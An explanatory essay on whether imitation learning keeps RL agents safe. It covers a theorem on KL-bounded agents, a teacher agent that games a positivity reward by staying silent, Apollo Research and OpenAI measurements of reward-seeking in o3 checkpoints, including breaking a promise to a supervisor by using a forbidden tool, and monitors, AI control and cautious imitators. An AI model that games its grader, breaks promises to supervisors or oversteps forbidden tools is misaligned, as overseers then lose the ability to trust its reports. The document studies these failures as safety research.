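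They prove that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. Their imitator, written ξ, considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. The agent wants to maximize some score U. Take any target v below the best expected score it could reach, and any event E that has never happened before. When E happens, there is a policy π that beats the target and whose divergence from the imitator, for the rest of the agent's life, is at most

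$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(\text{history})\big) \quad \text{bits}$$

K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes the thing in parentheses, and d is a small constant. The last term is the length of a program for one number that the search for the policy needs as an input. The proof goes like this:

1. Take any explanation of the demonstrator's behavior. Write a second program that acts the same way until E happens, and from then on acts to get a high score.
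2. The second program is only slightly longer, by the number of bits on the right-hand side. Call this number Δ. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two programs predict exactly the same actions, so no recording can favor one over the other.
4. When E happens, the imitator still gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the high-scoring policy. The agent can switch to that policy for at most Δ bits and need not pay again.

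E could be as simple as the calendar reaching a certain year. If Δ were 100 bits, the agent would need about 69 nats, and an allowance of 0.01 nats per token would reach that total after about 7,000 tokens.

More demonstrations hardly help. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, which rises over time only because the simpler events have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions however much driving they record.

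The theorem is about an imitator that no computer could run. It shows that a high-scoring policy fits within a small budget, but not that actual training would find it. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the reward differs from what people want, and high scores are harmful only if it does. They therefore looked for the same pattern in a real model.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In their experiment, an RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. The agent also started from Mixtral, and its design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

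With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, more silence was likely under the base model too, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not stay silent throughout, but it used most of its budget on silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher higher than the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and higher than the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

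Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the agent was further from real human conversation than its 10-nat budget suggested. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often and the 20-nat agents more often, although the average divergence per token was lower. They advise developers to track total divergence rather than the per-token average.

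The experiment shows that RL can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, and that staying there incurs little penalty. It doesn't confirm the theory's claim that the best-scoring policies are generally simple, because silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here.

### Only what every plausible demonstrator might do

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues replace the ordinary base model with the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger KL divergence, so

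$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{demonstrator})$$

Any agent within a given budget of the cautious imitator is therefore within the same budget of the real person. In the invoice example, the correct model gives forgery a probability of zero, so the lowest probability across the models is zero and no budget is large enough to allow forgery.

Nobody knows how to run this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the full set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The agent would also have to stop and ask for help when the explanations disagree. They concede that the method may limit how far an agent can outperform people, and aim for "non-catastrophic" and "decently-superhuman" performance.

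The choice of demonstrator would still matter a great deal, because the remedy keeps an agent from exploiting the imitator's ignorance but not the worst things that the demonstrators really do. Suppose the trusted policy imitates a person picked at random, and one person in a million would do something terrible. An agent with a budget of 20 nats could act like that person every time, since doing so uses only 13.8 nats.

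### Does RL teach models to please the grader?

The theorem assumes that the agent seeks a high score, but an agent trained by RL may not. Alex Turner pointed out in 2022 that a model can learn actions that earn reward without having any concept of reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether models come to aim at satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores their output. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

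It is usually impossible to see this from behavior alone, because the grader and the developers mostly want the same thing. The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If f is the style, the measure of reward-seeking is

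$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader likes } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader dislikes } f$$

A model that cares only about users would have a negative gap. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models may disbelieve such a statement or recognize it as a test.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead described conflicts among users, developers and a made-up EU law. RL had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

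Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the model had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. By the end of the run, its honesty depended mostly on whether it thought honesty would score well. An ordinary honesty test could easily miss this, because a model that believes graders reward honesty will pass.

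To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. That version's average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues report that a version of Kimi K2.5 trained in the same way changed much less, which fits other signs that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other goal.

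A KL penalty might do little to prevent this. People often ask themselves what an examiner wants to see, and they write about it, so a base model has probably learned to reason that way. If it did so once in 100 answers, an agent could do it every time with a KL divergence from the base model of 4.6 nats per answer. The o3 results don't show how strong a penalty OpenAI used or whether a stronger one would have helped.

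RL doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the increase. The amount and variety of RL may explain the difference. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. Working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one.

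Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more or less common during training. The aim is to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how traits that are already common before RL can gain the most from it. On that view, imitation could still influence what a model becomes after it outdoes its demonstrators, because imitation largely determines which traits the model has when RL begins.

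## What does dedicated research add to the work of frontier developers?

A few companies train the models that most of the safety arguments are about, and they decide how much imitation and RL to use in each one. They also have commercial reasons to fix many of imitation's problems. Researchers who study safe imitation for its own sake make a difference only if they find something these companies would have missed, found later or left unused.

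### Where imitation sits in frontier training

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described its training in unusual detail. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of its two V4 models, V4-Pro, went through three stages:

1. Pretraining on 33 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and long documents.
2. Training of separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each by SFT followed by RL.
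3. On-policy distillation, in which a single student writes answers and more than ten specialists act as its teachers.

The first and third stages use only imitation, and the second uses it in part. Distillation "entirely replaced" the stage of RL on mixed tasks used to train DeepSeek's previous models.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used a similar method for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. For each of three fields, it trained three teachers, each at a different level of reasoning effort, and distilled all nine into one model, according to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) presents RL as the highlight of post-training (all training after pretraining).

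The teachers in these final stages are models trained with RL, so a safety argument that assumes human demonstrators covers most of what the finished models learned in pretraining but little of what they learned afterward.

Developers can also combine specialists without distillation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training specialists by RL and then merging their weights into one model. Its developers avoided RL on mixed tasks partly because fast progress in some fields can harm performance in others.

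The leading American companies disclose less. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document about the models' training, tests and risks, Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private data sets, and synthetic data as training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Neither description shows how much each part contributed.

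There are better figures for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports its training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour. The table covers the final training runs of the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Part of training | GPU-hours | What the model learns from |
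|---|---|---|
| Shared stages, from pretraining through a first round of SFT | 1,120,912 | Text and example answers |
| Later stages of the reasoning version | 96,561 | Comparisons between answers, then rewards |
| Later stages of the chat version | 7,128 | Example answers, comparisons, then rewards |

Imitation therefore took about 92 percent of the GPU-hours in the reasoning version's final training. Experiments and failed runs used 82 percent of the project's GPU-hours, and counting them raises RL's share to 17 percent, or about 1.4 million of 8.34 million hours. Most of RL's compute goes to generating answers for the reward to score, since the reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average. The 8.34 million hours exclude another 4.9 million on a different type of chip, which the developers used to generate synthetic training data.

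RL's share of training compute will probably grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to training results and used it to compare 400 ways of splitting each computing budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose with the budget, although this is an extrapolation to models nobody trained. Published research has also shifted toward combining supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 74 percent of the studies it counted from 2024 used both, as did 71 percent of those from 2025.

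In these accounts, little of the imitation learning uses recordings of people doing the task. People usually publish the results of their work rather than every step they took. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that long-term planning and tool use are rare in natural data, so Moonshot generated synthetic examples and combined them with RL.

For a model that operates a computer, the closest equivalent of ALVINN's driver would be a skilled person whose computer recorded every click and keystroke. But *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a family of such models, reports that the core of their training data came from an automated generator. Anthropic's private data sets could include recordings of skilled work, but Anthropic describes them too generally to tell.

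Experts also designed some of the tasks that Sakana AI used to train its Fugu-Ultra model, according to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek used a small set of human annotations to help its models learn to grade answers.

### Robots and cars

Robotics relies more on demonstrations because physical practice takes more resources. Gao and colleagues point out that every real attempt takes time, equipment, energy and often a person to supervise the robot or reset the scene. A failed attempt may also break something. A language model can practice in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer that software can save and restore. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes to train and test K3, and could restore one in 49 milliseconds. If a robot needed a minute per attempt, including the reset, 51.2 million attempts would take a single robot about 97 years.

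Robot developers can make up for some of this with simulated practice, demonstrations from other robots and feedback from real use. They can also start with a model that already connects images with language, but the model still needs data from robots to turn that knowledge into movements.

The same reasoning probably applies to cars, although this is an inference from the risks and expense of practice rather than a finding about particular companies. Ordinary driving can supply recordings, while a learner that practices on public roads puts other people at risk. Simulators help only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, and in Geiger and Straehle's highway test the other cars didn't react to the learner at all. Research on learning from fixed recordings should matter more for robots and cars than for a language model that can practice with little risk or expense.

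### What developers do about the three problems

Developers deal with compounding errors mainly by training models on what happens after a mistake. RL does this when an agent must finish a long task to earn its reward, and on-policy distillation does it by grading text the student wrote. *Motif 3* (2026) adds a step during SFT. The developers use a preliminary model to search failed runs for the decisions most prone to failure, then combine examples based on those decisions with recordings of complete runs. They train the final model from the pretrained version and use the preliminary model only to prepare data.

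This resembles DAgger, but at this stage the final model doesn't get corrections on its own mistakes, which may differ from those in the failed runs.

Developers also reduce the number of initial errors. DeepSeek changed the format its models use to write commands to other programs, and found that the new format led to fewer failed commands. If mistakes compound, preventing the first one also prevents the later ones it would have caused.

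Developers usually address distribution shift by training on a wider range of situations. DeepSeek's system runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, from simple function calls to complete virtual machines. Developers also test for shifts they know about. OpenAI reports that it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that it had found in earlier tests. It also used automated attackers to search for new ones.

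Some safeguards work outside the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic gave Fable 5, the version for general release, additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Like Geiger and Straehle's safety layer for cars, these safeguards restrict what a learned policy can do.

Developers use filters and automatic checks on data of uncertain quality. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and template-based web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse from training on other models' output. *DeepSeek-V4* cites a published paper on this risk, so here too an academic idea influenced practice. Fara-1.5's developers trained on a generated run only if it passed three separate verifiers. They also chose the proportions of different kinds of data by trying many mixtures and measuring the results, which is a coarse version of selecting data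 by its effect on the policy. But even a strict check for success can't catch a harmful shortcut that completes the task unless someone designed the check to look for such shortcuts.

### The case that dedicated research is redundant

Developers have a strong reason to work on ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong file or getting stuck halfway through a task, because customers want reliable models. Companies also advertise alignment. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and attributes the model's alignment gains to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading during RL. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, but they show that OpenAI thinks alignment helps sell it.

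Engineers sometimes fix subtle statistical problems for the same reason. DeepSeek's computers may interrupt a model while it is writing an answer, because a more urgent job needs the chips or a part fails. Restarting the interrupted answers from scratch favors short answers.

Suppose half of a model's answers would be 1,000 tokens long and half 10,000, and there is a 10 percent chance of interruption in every 1,000 tokens. A short answer would finish without interruption 90 percent of the time and a long one 35 percent. If the model started a new answer after each interruption, about 72 percent of the finished answers would be short, and training on them would teach it to write shorter answers. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token, so the model can continue from where it stopped.

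Developers also have far more data and computing power than most outsiders. Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, most of them for experiments, which would cost about $17 million at an assumed $2 per hour. Outsiders depend heavily on models that others have trained and released. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, the share of studies using open-weight models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025, while the share using companies' closed models fell from 32 to 11 percent. Results from open models may not apply to the closed models that matter most.

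AI agents can now do much of the routine work too. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyzed 1,338 attempts by coding agents to improve a base model. On average, agents did 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per attempt, and their models beat the base model on all seven benchmarks. In one case, Claude Code trained four successive versions by SFT and raised a score on school mathematics problems from 10 to 65 percent within four hours. Researchers who mainly improve SFT recipes therefore have less and less to add. But cheap agents could also help outsiders test more ideas, as long as they have the chips to do so.

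Dedicated research may also speed up the development of more capable AI. An agent that makes fewer unrepaired errors per step can complete longer tasks. It is safer when given the same tasks as before, but it also becomes useful for longer projects, including harmful ones. On-policy distillation, for example, trains a model on its own mistakes and, by Thinking Machines Lab's estimate, takes far less computation than further SFT.

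Outside research on safety methods may be useful even when developers would find a method themselves or have no reason of their own to use it. If a method improves the product, developers will probably find it eventually, and publishing it early mostly speeds them up. But a safety method that arrives two years earlier may also protect models that would otherwise have gone without it. If a method doesn't improve the product, developers won't gain from using it, but regulators, insurers and large customers might require it.

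### The case that it is needed

Commercial testing mostly measures average performance. Suppose a change in training raises an agent's success rate from 95 to 97 percent but doubles its risk of causing a disaster from one to two in ten million tasks. In a test of 10,000 tasks, the agent would complete about 200 more, while the expected number of disasters would rise from 0.001 to 0.002. The developer would see the improvement but almost certainly miss the added danger. Over a billion tasks, the change would cause about 100 additional disasters.

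Developers look for rare failures, as OpenAI does with automated attackers, but the examples they find don't prove a limit on how often failures happen. AISI makes a similar criticism of developers' work on pretraining data. It acknowledges that they put much effort into filtering, but argues that their dominant aim remains "to drive cross-entropy loss down as quickly as possible". This loss is the logarithmic loss of behavior cloning, averaged over the data, and developers can reduce it without knowing what each part of the data teaches the model.

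Asking for help also costs money. Gao and colleagues note that robots that need fewer interventions may be cheaper to run, but that withholding necessary help can make them unsafe. A hypothetical example shows how a developer and the public could reach different conclusions about when an agent should ask. Suppose an agent asks a question in 4 percent of its tasks, and each answer takes five minutes from a person who costs $60 an hour, for an average of 20 cents per task. If asking prevents one $10 million disaster in every ten million tasks, the questions are worth $1 per task to society as a whole. But if the developer and its customers would bear only a tenth of the damage, the questions save them only 10 cents per task, which is less than the 20 cents they pay for the answers.

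Developers have an even stronger incentive to choose RL over imitation. Morrison and colleagues report that RL raised Olmo 3's scores by 8 to 13 points on following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning, compared with the previous training stage. A developer that relied on imitation alone would give up such gains while its competitors kept them.

Developers can drop even the KL penalty, a safeguard that keeps RL close to an imitator, when they expect better results without it. Sakana AI did so when it trained Fugu-Ultra, which divides tasks among other companies' models. This is only one example, so it doesn't establish what most developers do.

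Developers rarely publish their reasons for leaving out a safety method, so we can only infer that commercial pressure explains these choices. The inference is fairly strong for RL, because the gains are large and easy to measure. It is weaker for worst-case guarantees, which don't yet work on large models, so developers may ignore them for that reason too.

### An idea that reached practice

DAgger took about 15 years to reach frontier training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011, and researchers used it and its variants in robotics for over a decade. In 2025, an article by Thinking Machines Lab cited it as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* cites that article and a 2024 paper by Gu and co-authors as sources for the method that produced its final models.

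DeepSeek had to solve an engineering problem that didn't arise in the original research. Grading a student model takes less compute if the grade uses only the probability that the teacher model gives to each token the student wrote, but DeepSeek reports that such grades are noisy and often make training unstable. It therefore compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, at every position in the text.

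Storing the probabilities of every vocabulary token for more than ten teachers would take too much space. DeepSeek instead stored each teacher's last internal state and recalculated the probabilities when it needed them. For a model of V4-Pro's size, this state has 7,168 numbers per token, about an eighteenth of the vocabulary size. DeepSeek also sorted the training examples by teacher, so the chips never had to hold more than one teacher's final layer at a time.

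This history supports both sides. Outsiders supplied a useful idea long before frontier developers needed it, and DeepSeek did the engineering that made it work at this scale. But DeepSeek adopted it to combine the skills of its specialist models without the losses that DeepSeek says often come from merging weights or from mixed RL. The method spread because it was efficient, as the redundancy argument predicts. Someone at a developer might well have thought of it without DAgger, since RL already trains models on their own outputs, but we can't know.

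DAgger's guarantee did not carry over to distillation as DeepSeek uses it. DeepSeek justifies the method by its stable training and good results. A student may match its teachers more closely on average while its worst possible behavior remains unknown.

### An idea that did not

The idea of a learner that asks for help instead of risking a mistake predates DAgger. Li, Littman and Walsh described KWIK learning in 2008, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda published their cautious imitator in 2022. The training pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* consists of pretraining, SFT, RL and distillation, with no step in which the model compares several explanations of its demonstrators' behavior and asks a person when those explanations conflict.

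OpenAI has a feature with a loosely similar purpose, which can make Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra then becomes more careful when the user may be dangerous, whereas the cautious imitator becomes more careful when it is uncertain what its demonstrator would do.

Cost is one likely reason why developers haven't adopted the cautious imitator. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token. Running ten such models to look for disagreements would use 490 billion, and developers would also have to pay people to answer the imitator's questions. DeepSeek already had more than ten teachers during training, but it couldn't easily have used them for this purpose. A coding specialist and a mathematics specialist may disagree because only one of them knows the subject, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the student should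 ask for help.

The theory also has weaknesses that would leave developers without a usable version even if they faced no commercial pressure. Its guarantees assume that one of the learner's models is correct, and its proven upper bounds on how many questions the learner will ask are far too high to be useful.

A cheaper version, such as the tool for requesting help that Chen and colleagues gave to software repair agents, would be a better test of the incentives argument. The tool made the agents far less likely to continue until their budget ran out. It offers no guarantee, but it costs little and makes the product better, so if the redundancy argument is right, developers should soon adopt something like it. The argument gives no reason to expect them to fund a proof that an agent will almost never fail to ask for help. The results date from 2026, which is too recent to show whether developers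 will do either.

### What Anthropic and public funders ask outsiders to study

In 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of technical research that outsiders can do today and that the team thinks developers will find useful for making future systems safe. The main categories are evaluating capabilities and alignment, understanding what models are "thinking", AI control, scalable oversight and robustness against attackers. AI control means surrounding a model with enough safeguards that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Scalable oversight means judging work that is too difficult for people to judge unaided.

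Imitation isn't one of these categories, but several of the problems are closely related to it. One is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker system supervises the training of a stronger one. Anthropic cites an experiment in which GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4. The strong model might copy the weak one's mistakes, or it might infer the intended task and do it better. This is the problem of learning from demonstrators of uncertain quality, in the case where the learner is more capable than the demonstrator.

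Monitors also suffer from distribution shift. A developer can train a simple program to detect from a model's internal activity when the model is, say, writing insecure code. If the training examples came from a fixed synthetic data set, the monitor may fail on what the model writes on its own. The list calls this shift particularly important. It also suggests anomaly detectors, which flag unusual inputs or internal activity without knowing in advance what a dangerous failure looks like. People could then label the flagged cases and use them to improve the monitor, much as the demonstrator in DAgger labels the unfamiliar situations the learner reaches.

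In its learning-theory agenda, AISI goes further toward guarantees. It asks whether something like training on the system's own behavior could happen during use, on actions the system is only considering. Unlike with DAgger, the system could then receive a correction before it made an irreversible mistake. AISI also asks what could limit the harm in the small fraction of cases where an oversight method fails. The table matches the two agendas with the problems in imitation learning. This matching is an interpretation, since neither document is organized this way.

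| Problem in imitation learning | Closest topic in Anthropic's list | Closest topic in AISI's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | Monitoring an agent's inputs and outputs | Correcting candidate actions before the system takes one |
| Distribution shift | Anomaly detection; monitors that work on the model's own outputs | Predicting when models that seem aligned in training will stop behaving well |
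| Uncertain quality | Learning from weak or mistaken supervisors | Finding the smallest set of data behind a harmful ability |
| Knowing when to ask | Sending unusual inputs to people | Abstention with a limit on total regret |

AISI asks two further questions that bear on the pipelines above. The first is how quickly models forget safety constraints as developers keep fine-tuning them, and whether theory can put an upper limit on the rate. The second is whether researchers can prove guarantees for agents that could run on frontier developers' hardware, rather than for idealized learners that no computer could run. Such guarantees would remove one of the main obstacles to using the cautious imitator.

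Public money can also pay for measurements that companies have little reason to publish. The US National Science Foundation supported the work of Morrison and colleagues, who broke down Olmo 3's computing by training stage and say that developers report almost none of these figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's training still consists of imitation.

The missing category in Anthropic's list is only weak evidence that the company sees no need for dedicated research on imitation, because the team calls the list a "tasting menu" and doesn't claim that it is complete. The team also writes that it would like to see progress in many of the directions but lacks the capacity to invest in them itself, which counts against the claim that developers' resources make outside work redundant. Even a company with billions of dollars in revenue leaves some safety problems to others,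 although it chose to list problems whose solutions it expects developers to find useful.
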